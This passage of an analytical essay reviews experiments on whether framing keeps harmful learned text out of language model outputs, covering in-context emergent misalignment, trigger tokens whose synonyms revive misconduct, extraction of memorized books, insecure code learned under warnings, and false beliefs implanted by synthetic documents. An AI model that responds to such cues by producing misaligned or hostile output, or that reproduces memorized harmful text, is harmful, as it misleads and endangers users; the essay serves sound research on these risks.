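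The researchers measured emergent misalignment, in which bad examples on one narrow subject lead a model to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated ones. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In one version, the advice appeared as assistant answers to user questions, with the next answer left blank. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from third-party documents, without the users' questions. The model then answered 64 questions on a wide range of topics. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of advice for each subject, which gave 640 answers per version.

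When the advice was laid out as answers to continue, 30.6% of replies were misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% when the same advice was laid out as documents. The rate was higher with the answer format for all ten sets of advice. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the replies. Human raters who didn't know which version they were looking at found a similar difference in a sample of 320 replies.

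Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so a bad answer to one of them might just have been more of the same kind of advice. Liu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 35 questions with no such connection, on topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. The gaps persisted, at 27.4 and 30.0 points.

The two versions differ in several ways, so the researchers then changed one feature at a time. The table gives results for a single set of financial advice, with 128 replies per row.

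| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, next answer left blank | 37.5% |
| Third-party documents | 0% |
| Documents without their heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
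| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the answers were labelled as negative examples. The documents, which had not caused misaligned replies before, became the most effective version once the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way. When the researchers paired such a request with sensible advice of the same length, none of the replies was misaligned, so the effect required both harmful content and a request to continue it.

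This suggests that a prompt supplies a matching frame only when it leaves room for the speaker's next words. A prompt with the newspaper article about Torvek and a question about the stage dispute contains his words but doesn't leave room for more, whereas a script with three of his speeches, followed by his name and a blank line, does. The openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* that ended inside a quotation, and the story that broke off at the chatbot's answer, also left room. For premise 2, then, ordinary discussion of harmful speech is much less of a problem than the amount of quoted material in ordinary prompts would suggest.

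The distinction between a document and an invitation is not always clear, however. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with new questions and four text formats. The document version gave no misaligned replies in seven of eight cases. The exception was sports advice in a plain transcript format, where 11.4% of replies were misaligned. This may be because a transcript looks more like a conversation in progress than the other formats do, but the same format gave no misaligned replies for finance.

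Companies often connect a model to a search system that fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, so a user may not know what the prompt contains. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and had such a system choose eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents neutrally as evidence, 1.0% of answers to financial questions and 2.6% of answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt instead presented the same documents as examples to follow, the rates were 18.8% for finance and 54.5% for sports.

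For some models, it also matters who appears to have written the harmful text. The researchers put the advice either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool it had called, then asked for more. Gemini complied at similar rates in both cases, around 45% to 52%. Grok 4.1, from xAI, complied in 35.2% of finance replies and 19.0% of sports replies when the advice seemed to be its own, but in less than 2% when the advice came from a tool.

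Three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, gave no misaligned replies in either version, and Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect. The first three were tested with only 32 replies per condition, and a model that gave misaligned replies 5% of the time would still give none in 32 about one time in five. A larger set of tests on openly available models from the Qwen and Mistral families also found no consistent gap between the versions, mostly because those models refused or became incoherent. All of these models can presumably recognise an invitation to continue, so they probably differ in how they have learned to respond to it.

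Adding examples did not always strengthen the match, either. With one set of financial advice, the rate on Gemini was about 40% for two to eight examples but fell to 7.8% for 64, as the model refused more often. A longer run of bad answers should make a pure text predictor more likely to produce another, but it may make an assistant more likely to refuse.

Finally, the researchers tried a system message, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation, to label the supplied text as untrusted evidence. The prompts explicitly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern, and some included a false claim of authority. Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of replies were misaligned. With it, no replies were misaligned in any of the four combinations of subject and prompt, at 105 replies each. The user's text was identical in both cases, so the developer's frame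 overrode the user's. But Liu and colleagues fixed the prompts in advance and did not let anyone adapt them to get around the message.

### A boundary around one token

Their experiment leaves open whether behavior that a model has learned in training can be just as easy to elicit. O'Brien and colleagues test this directly by trying to tie unsafe behavior to a frame that no ordinary prompt could contain. If premise 2 can be made true by design, it should be true in their setup.

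The researchers used the invented token, which had no previous meaning for the model, as the frame. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of made-up documents. These described AI systems that behave badly when the token is present and well when it is absent, usually with a comment attributing the behavior to the context. After some ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations with risky financial, medical and sports advice. These conversations included a system message with the token, stating that the model was in the special mode. The researchers then tested the model without the token.

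On new questions about the same subjects, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.21. The rate was 0.49 for a comparison model given the same risky fine-tuning but not the special documents. Across six tests of broader misconduct, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41, respectively. The token therefore reduced bad conduct by more than half, though about one misaligned answer in five is still high when the frame is entirely absent.

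The researchers then replaced the plain system message with others that described the assistant as in some other special mode. None of these messages contained the token.

| Word in the system message | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "sandbox" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "simulation" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "quarantine" | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| None (comparison model) | 0.49 | 0.41 |

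The word "quarantine", which is closest to the token's intended meaning, removed all of the protection on risky advice and most of it elsewhere. The same messages had produced almost no misaligned answers before the risky fine-tuning. This behavior therefore came from training, unlike the behavior in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and one loosely related word was enough to bring it back.

Each of these messages also repeated the sentence pattern of the training messages, with a different word in place of the token, and the researchers did not try the pattern with an unrelated word. The differences between the three words' results must come from the words themselves, but they are smaller than the difference between the plain message and any of the three. The pattern might explain some of that larger difference. This would not make premise 2 more plausible, because a sentence pattern is an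 even looser cue than a synonym.

In another experiment, the model learned a cue that nobody had intended. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, to train it to give risky advice while following precise formatting instructions. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to unrelated questions made misaligned answers more common, even without the token. The instructions had always accompanied the risky advice in training, so the model had learned them as part of the frame. People often ask for particular formats, so they could supply a matching frame without knowing it.

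Findings like these make it hard to distinguish a matching frame from leakage. If "sandbox" counts as a match, then misconduct after that word is a failure of premise 2. If it doesn't, the same misconduct is leakage and a failure of premise 3. The argument for protection fails either way, because it requires a frame that is both absent from ordinary prompts and necessary for the speech. A natural frame such as fiction or news is less likely to meet both conditions than an invented token, because it has far more related words, layouts and phrases around it. Premise 2 holds for the original opening words of Torvek's speech. It is doubtful for genre and speaker, since people write villains every day, and it fails for loose cues in any model that responds to them.

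Developers can stop a model from writing an invented token, much as Korbak and colleagues blocked their labels, but this does not stop a user from writing a synonym. The method's results also varied between models. It was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced broader misconduct but not risky advice. Adding documents did not reliably help. In separate trials on the 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of risky advice was lowest, at 0.26, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 0.38 with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that so many examples of misbehaving AI systems may have made the misbehaviour more salient to the model than the condition attached to it.

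## Word-for-word reproduction of memorized passages

Even when a prompt repeats the novel's words up to the microphone, a model usually writes something new that only resembles Torvek's speech. It reproduces the original when training has made nearly every word of it close to certain, which happens for a small share of the training text. The number of copies in the training data strongly affects whether this happens, and no measurement so far suggests that quotation marks prevent it.

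### Fifty tokens in a row

Researchers study this through extraction: they give a model the words that come before a passage and measure how likely it is to continue with the passage itself. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) take 100 tokens of a book, give the model the first 50, and compute the probability that it would write exactly the other 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each given everything before it:

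P(passage | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Small differences in the probability of each token become enormous over a 50-token passage, because the probabilities multiply. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model recites the whole passage in about three attempts out of five. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about one attempt in 200. At 0.5, which would still be a good guess for ordinary prose, it does so in less than one attempt in a quadrillion.

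Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% probability of generating it, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that a model can't reach this threshold just by writing fluent English, they also tested books published after the models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold. In one of the novels, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

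Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages it had never trained on. The model's next ten tokens matched the original exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the others. So about a quarter of the apparent memorization at this length is predictable text. The problem is probably worse for speeches like Torvek's, which are full of stock phrases. If a new villain written by a model shares six words with Torvek, the model may have learned them from other demagogues' speeches.

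The same work shows that a model can memorize a passage without being likely to recite it. Unfamiliar 50-token book passages are so improbable that, for one large model, a probability of 10⁻²¹ was enough to indicate memorization. Nobody will ever see a passage that improbable in the output. Such memorization matters in a lawsuit about what a model contains, but the people Torvek attacks are affected only by what the model writes.

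Counting only exact matches, however, misses some recitation that people would care about, such as a version of Torvek's speech with one changed word that a crowd would not notice. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One model had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage exactly, and chances of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two nearly identical versions, so it would produce some form of the passage at least 35.8% of the time. Allowing for small changes raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B.

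### Novels that models know by heart

Memorization of fiction has been measured best in books. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues ran their test on 14 models that anyone can download, using the full text of 200 books, both novels and non-fiction. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized the most, but still only about 0.6% of passages on average in Books3, the pirated collection from which the 200 books came.

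This average includes some extreme cases. Less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was extractable from any model, while about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Passages that the model would recite at least half the time made up 43% of the Harry Potter text. Given only the first few words of the book, the model produced nearly all of its 304 pages. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

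The same model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, including what its villains say, such as the slogans of an invented dictatorship and a torturer's long defence of power. The fictional framing did not stop the model from learning these words exactly, which is expected because training gives quoted tokens the same weight as other tokens.

These tests gave base models the book's own text, so the results are compatible with premise 1. The degree of match also matters strongly. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with an opening of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. More of the original text leaves less doubt about which document the model should continue.

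A book's presence in the training data doesn't show how much of it a model has memorized. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% from two models of similar size, by DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had probably trained on at least parts of such books. Safeguards make memorization harder to measure in deployed assistants. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still obtained long, nearly exact stretches of books from some of them, though most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less.

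### Why copies matter

Each copy of a passage adds its words to the training loss again, so training further raises their probability. To measure this effect, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that any difference in memorization came from the number of copies and not from some passages being easier to learn.

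More copies of a passage led to more memorization, but the same number of copies led to less memorization in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. The larger models needed fewer copies. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them.

Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make it measurably more probable in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set, but a test of exact recitation showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. If the same holds for Torvek's speech, a model whose training data included it in three documents would give his words a slightly higher probability but would probably not recite them.

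In the experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books equally often. The smaller model memorized both about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better on the popular books. So a famous text is probably easier to extract mainly because the training data contains more copies of it.

Suppose Torvek's novel becomes a classic, and 5,000 web pages quote the harvest speech in reviews, lessons and condemnations. A man also posts his own sincere attack on a neighbouring people once, on a forum that hardly anyone reads. The model is far more likely to be able to recite the harvest speech, even though nobody in the data asserted it, because the training data contains thousands of copies of that speech and only one of the man's post.

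In the 200-book study, Phi 4 could complete a few passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, even though its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Coates quotes these passages from other sources, including the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Cooper and colleagues think the model learned them from the many other places where they appear.

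People often shorten quotations or get a word wrong, but repeated inexact copies still contribute to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on books into which they had inserted artificial sequences of 100 tokens. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished these sequences from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When the researchers replaced four tokens in each of the repeats, the score was still 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68. The scores measure whether training on a sequence left a trace in the model, not whether the model can recite it, but they suggest that a thousand slightly different quotations of a speech produce much of the memorization that a thousand exact ones would.

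If the copies differ more than that, the model may learn something other than the wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorization from factual memorization, where the model restates the content in new words, and from stylistic memorization, where it reproduces only the style. They trained models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text. After enough repetition, the models could recite the endings of these documents, but almost never the endings of similar documents that the researchers had held back from training.

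Shorter training on varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts about the same events, improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Training on structured lists of the same facts helped least, although the models quickly memorized the lists. There were far fewer lists, so the models also went through them more often, which makes it hard to separate the effect of format from that of repetition. Scores also rose somewhat on questions about events the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement may have come from style rather than facts.

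Retellings of Torvek's speech in other people's words would therefore presumably add little to a model's ability to recite it.

### When the prompt only describes the passage

The book tests above begin with text from the book itself, but people who want a scene usually describe it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

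They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside a run of at least five consecutive words that the model also wrote. For each excerpt, they generated 100 outputs, discarded overlaps with the summary and pooled the remaining matches. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for some books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Because 85–90% is a maximum and 7.36% is an average, comparing them overstates the typical gain.

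Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long passages by more than 30 other writers. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on computer-generated stories brought out almost no long passages. The researchers infer that training on text like Woolf's, which was almost certainly in the models' pre-training data, makes other memorized text accessible again.

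In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) strongly criticizes the coverage figures, pointing out that they count matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The pooled outputs also contain about 100 times as much text as the book, which gives common phrases many chances to match. The summaries are half as long as the excerpts and follow the same order, so they may give away some of the wording. The researchers also did not test books that the models could not have seen.

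These objections are convincing for the 85–90% figure. The same measure gave much lower scores before fine-tuning, so chance and leaked wording could explain the whole rise only if they had increased a great deal. But fine-tuning on novels could increase chance matches by making the output sound more like a novel, and nobody can say by how much without a test on unseen books. Cooper accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction.

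A developer who tested GPT-4o with plot summaries before fine-tuning would have found almost no recitation, even though the model had already memorized the passages. The fine-tuned models also often responded to a summary of one excerpt with text from another. About 40% of GPT-4o's verbatim runs longer than 20 words came from an excerpt other than the one summarized, and these excerpts tended to resemble the summary in meaning. So a model fine-tuned this way could conceivably respond to a description of another rally with part of Torvek's speech.

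### Deleting the exact copies

A developer might try to prevent recitation by removing the passage from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

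The researchers searched the new model's training data for a random handful of these sequences and found near-duplicates of each one. One was the famous sentence from the American Declaration of Independence, in a version that adds "(and women)". Deleting that version still leaves the pages that quote the original. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that a model trained on near-duplicates of a text has, for practical purposes, trained on the text itself. On this view, the result is mainly evidence of how hard it is to remove a text completely, and less of what models can do with unseen text.

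A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the share to about 1%. The remaining cases were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Strict deletion can therefore prevent nearly all recitation, but like a filter for hateful vocabulary, it also removes quotations.

Deleting only the asserted copies of a speech is a much weaker measure than either filter. Suppose some of Torvek's admirers start posting his speech in earnest, and a developer removes their posts but keeps the novel, the reviews and the lessons. The exact copies in those documents remain, and for a notorious speech they probably far outnumber the posts. The model would lose examples of people meaning the words, which might affect its conduct, but it would have nearly as many chances to memorize the words. If one person posted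 an obscure speech once, deletion would remove the only copy, but the model probably could not have recited it anyway. To keep the quotations without teaching the model to recite them, a developer would have to change how the model is trained on them, for example by loss masking.

All these experiments used books, encyclopedia articles, ordinary web pages or artificial text, so applying their results to hateful speech is an inference. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimate that Dolma, an open dataset used to train the OLMo models, contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content and hate speech, including direct calls for violence. They did not measure how much of this material a model can recite.

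Ordinary training treats hateful words like any others, so repetition should affect them in the same way. It is less clear how often particular passages recur in the training data, because developers' filters remove some copies while sympathisers and critics keep making new ones. The usual measures of memorization also work best on long passages. A six-word slogan is too short for the 50-token test, even if a model has learned it from ten thousand pages that condemn it.

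## Text learned only with a warning, a disclaimer or a penalty

Premise 3 of the argument for protection is that without the frame, learned speech stays out of the output and the model's conduct is unchanged. The premise should be easiest to defend when the training text includes a rejection of the speech. The novel only attributes the harvest speech to Torvek, whereas the lesson sheet includes an explanation of why it is dangerous. If explicit rejection does not keep a passage out of ordinary answers, a quotation mark or a character's name probably won't either.

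In one experiment, researchers put warnings around insecure code and measured whether the model still wrote such code. Another used false documents with disclaimers and measured whether the model acted as if the rejected claims were true. A third penalized a model for writing certain passwords and measured whether it retained text that training had only discouraged. A model can do any of these without the others. It might recite Torvek's speech on request and still answer that drought caused the bad harvest, or it might blame the Ostrel in an answer about grain prices without using any of Torvek's phrases.

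### Insecure code under a warning

Enkhbayar fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on each of the four kinds of text described earlier, which range from insecure code presented as correct to passing references such as fiction about hacking. He fine-tuned a fifth copy on secure code only. He then asked each model for ordinary code, such as a database query or a login check, and counted the outputs with security flaws.

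| Training set | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code surrounded by warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references, including fiction | 23.3% | 0% |
| Only secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Training on insecure code surrounded by warnings raised the rate of insecure output from 16.7% to 76.7%, nearly as much as training on such code without warnings. The prompts asked for working software and contained no warnings, but the model trained with warnings wrote the warning text itself in every output and usually followed it with insecure code, as in its training data.

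The argument for protection overlooks the possibility that a model will supply the frame itself. The model's insecure code always came with a warning, as premise 1 predicts, but the model wrote the warning itself. The labelled model could likewise have written "bad" by itself if Korbak and colleagues had not blocked that label. In the equivalent case for Torvek, a user would ask for a short political speech and get a lesson heading, a note about propaganda, and then an attack on the Ostrel.

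Insecure code that comes with a warning is somewhat less dangerous than the same code without one, because a programmer who reads the warning may decide not to use the code. But anyone can delete the warning, and comments don't affect how a program runs. All of this model's outputs had a warning but only 76.7% contained insecure code, so the warnings didn't show which outputs were insecure.

The rate itself probably does not carry over to pre-training. Enkhbayar describes the flagged material as a small fraction of each training set, so it is puzzling that the model wrote a warning every time, and he does not explain why. Pre-training text is far larger and more varied, and most login checks in it come without a warning, so a model trained on it would presumably start with one much less often.

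The experiment also seems to have been small. Enkhbayar does not report the number of outputs, but all six rates of insecure code are multiples of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 per model. In that case, the plain code led to 25 insecure outputs and the code with warnings led to 23. He correctly calls these rates statistically indistinguishable, but that does not justify treating them as equivalent, as he does. With 30 outputs per model, the data would be compatible with warnings having any effect from lowering the rate by about 27 percentage points to raising it by about 13.

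The same problem affects his finding that even prose descriptions of flaws double the rate. With 30 outputs each, that would be 10 insecure outputs against 5 for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance, unlike the jump from 5 to 23. So the experiment gives good evidence that warnings fail to cancel the effect of showing a model insecure code, but it does not establish that they have no effect. The lower rate for prose descriptions is some reason to rewrite a harmful passage rather than put a warning on it.

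The training set with passing references contained no insecure code, so its low rate does not show that fiction protects. It is most like a novel that mentions Torvek's speech without printing any of it. To test quotation, someone would have to put the complete code into a character's dialogue or a news report and compare the result with those from the other training sets.

Models are also more prone to write insecure code than hate speech. The untrained model already wrote insecure code in one output out of six, probably because such flaws are common mistakes in otherwise useful programs. An assistant asked for help with a spreadsheet has no similar tendency to insult a neighbouring people, and assistant training specifically discourages it. The result is therefore better evidence of how warnings work in training than of how often a model would produce hate speech.

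### What the model represents in both cases

To explain the result, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. Feature 8684, which is associated with code execution, had an activation of 150 to 180 when a model generated insecure code, whether or not there was a warning. For secure code it stayed below 20. He also trained a simple classifier to recognise insecure output from the model's internal activity. Although he trained it only on examples without warnings, it also recognised the examples with warnings, with 100% confidence.

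He concludes that describing a flaw and producing one are the same operation for the model, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Both kinds of output contained insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. A careful human reader would also recognise the same flaw with or without a warning. The classifier had learned to separate insecure code from secure code, and nothing in its training required it to detect warnings. The model could represent the code the same way in both cases and represent the warning separately.

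He also found that the classifier's confidence fell to about 0.10 when a conversational introduction came before the insecure code, which suggests that the surrounding text does affect the model's internal activity. The features came from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and not from the Llama model that he had fine-tuned on warnings. Code learned under a warning is plausibly available in other contexts, since the model uses some of the same features for both, but this doesn't show that the model cannot tell a warning from a recommendation.

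Enkhbayar also tried to remove the habit afterwards. Suppressing four related features while the model was writing left the rate of insecure code at 88%, but suppressing them during further fine-tuning brought it to zero. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, but those tests seem to have started from a rate of only 7%, which left little to reduce. Neither 7% nor 88% matches the 76.7% in the main experiment, and he does not explain the difference.

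### Frames that protect conduct but not content

Premise 3 makes one claim about the speech and another about the model's conduct, and a frame can make one hold without the other. For example, training GPT-4.1 with an instruction that described it as malicious made it far less hostile, but it still wrote insecure code, as Enkhbayar's much smaller model did.

That experiment also casts doubt on his view that a model learns what follows a frame without regard to its meaning. Tan and colleagues compared several instructions and found that only those describing the unwanted behaviour reduced the general hostility. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention them failed. They suggest that an accurate description makes the bad behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model as a whole less. A heading such as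 "propaganda speech against a minority" might similarly limit how much Torvek's speech affects the model's other behaviour, though it would not prevent the model from learning the speech.

Explanations of purpose seem to work similarly. In earlier experiments, models trained on insecure code did not become broadly hostile if the users in the training data had asked for the code for educational purposes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and found the same result on the standard questions. But the hostility appeared when they added cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The history teacher's ordinary request for help could contain such a cue.

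A cue can trigger bad behaviour even if its meaning differs from that of the original frame. After Dubiński and colleagues trained models with instructions that presented bad behaviour as acceptable, harmless instructions of a similar form could trigger misconduct, as could instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

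### False claims under a disclaimer

A model can also learn that an accusation is true without learning its wording. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with four groups of false claims. Egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Subtle claims were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups were plausible but false reports of events, one covering events before the model's training data ended and the other covering events after.

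For each claim, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They tested whether the model behaved as if it believed the claim. For example, they tested the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F by asking the model to write code for a smart oven. Models usually applied the claims in such tasks, but applied egregious ones less reliably.

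The researchers repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, describing each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

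When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimers and identified the documents as false. They leave open whether the model fails to use this ability during training or uses it and learns the claims anyway. The training loss does not require the model to use this ability.

In this experiment, the plausibility of a claim to the untrained model was a good predictor of how well training implanted it. A model has learned nothing about the Ostrel that contradicts Torvek's accusation, and a people could ruin a harvest without violating any law of physics. His accusation is therefore closer to the claims for which disclaimers did almost nothing than to the claim about gravity. But a model has been trained on a great deal of text about scapegoating, which might make it less likely to accept this kind of claim.

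However, the experiment probably exaggerates the risk from real warnings. Below the disclaimer, each document argued for the false claim as if it were true. A history lesson or a fact-check usually disputes the claim throughout and gives the correct explanation, which the model also learns. Implanting a claim also typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, so three documents about Torvek would be far too few. Thousands of pages could repeat an accusation in order to refute it, but they would repeat the refutation just as often.

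The apparent source of a claim also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model believed the claim about equally strongly each time. They did not try sources that a reader would distrust, so it is unclear whether attributing the accusation to a dictator would weaken the model's belief in it. The experiments also covered only factual claims, so they do not show whether a disclaimer would keep a model from adopting the contempt in Torvek's speech.

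### Bringing up the claim and believing it

Without precautions, the fine-tuned models also mentioned the implanted claims where they did not belong. One claim was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had shown excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model brings up this drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. This is leakage in the same sense as blaming the Ostrel when asked about grain prices, though the drug is at least loosely related to the question.

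Mixing in the ordinary web pages during training reduced it, as did putting a short, loss-masked tag in front of every synthetic document. The model then learned to bring up the claim mainly after the tag, but it still tended to answer as if the claim were true when someone asked about the subject directly.

The standard training included both changes, so the models that still believed the claim despite the disclaimers had already learned not to mention it elsewhere. A developer who checked only whether a model spontaneously mentions the Ostrel could therefore miss that it accepts the accusation. A frame that keeps the speech out of unrelated answers is not enough for premise 3 if the model still reasons from what the speech asserts.

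### Training a model to pretend

In the same series of experiments, one kind of frame did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that listed the false claims, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model did not believe even the plausible claims.

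Only the combination of a conversation and an instruction to pretend prevented belief in every kind of claim. Disclaimers inside conversations weakened belief only in the egregious claims, just as they had in documents. An instruction to pretend at the top of a document prevented belief in egregious claims but only weakened it in others.

Slocum and colleagues think that such training mostly changes how the model behaves in a role, and leaves unchanged the character that normally answers questions truthfully. The instruction to play a part does seem to matter. A simpler explanation would be that the instruction had already stated the claims, so the model could predict its lines without learning anything new, but the longer disclaimer also summarised the claims and had little effect on the plausible ones. However, the researchers did not look inside the model to see whether a separate role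 had absorbed the training.

This is the best evidence for premise 3 in these experiments, and it bears on fiction. On Searle's account, a novelist pretends to assert things, and a model that writes Torvek's lines might learn them as part of a pretence. But novels don't normally come with an instruction to pretend, and in pre-training they appear as documents, the format in which pretending worked less well. Models fine-tuned on stories can also adopt the characters' conduct, so the protection isn't automatic. Even if a model learned the speech only as part of a role, a user could still ask it to play that role.

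A newer method is designed to let the prompt control what a model believes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document, a tag stated the claim that the document would treat as true. They masked the tag from the loss and added ordinary conversations with an empty tag or none. They wanted a model that would believe whatever a tester put in the tag, which is useful for checking how a model behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested.

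They then put claims in the tag that the model had never seen in training. On simple questions, it acted as if these claims were true, without citing the prompt as its source, in 86% of responses, compared with 9% for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, whereas models trained on the documents for a single claim tended to lose it. But when a user pushed back, it gave up a claim more readily than a model trained on that claim alone.

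Training can thus make a model treat false claims as true on request while doing less damage to its general ability to tell what is real. Using this as a defence against speech like Torvek's would have a drawback, because whether the model treats the accusation as true would depend on the prompt. The method also used a purpose-made tag and examples of how to behave without it, and novels and newspaper articles come with neither.

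### Passwords that training only discouraged

A penalty trains the model to make the text less probable, which a warning or a disclaimer does not. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could still learn to produce text that it had seen only with a penalty. He used Pythia-160M, a very small model even in 2023, and random passwords made of 16 tokens from a set of 26.

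Roger first taught the model to write random passwords. He then penalized 2,560 particular passwords, showing each one 60 times after the word "regular". For this he used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of texts and makes one more probable and the other less. In the last phase, he trained the model to produce 95% of the penalized passwords after the word "reverse", while still penalizing all of them after "regular". He never trained the model to produce the other 5%, or 128 passwords.

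After "reverse", those 128 passwords nevertheless became more probable than chance. At its peak, the increase averaged 13% per token over eight runs, which raised a typical token's probability from about 3.8% to about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens the increases multiply, making a complete password about seven times as probable as a random guess, but the chance of the model writing one was still less than one in a sextillion. Random passwords that the model had not seen showed no such increase, which suggests that the penalty had left some memory of the 128.

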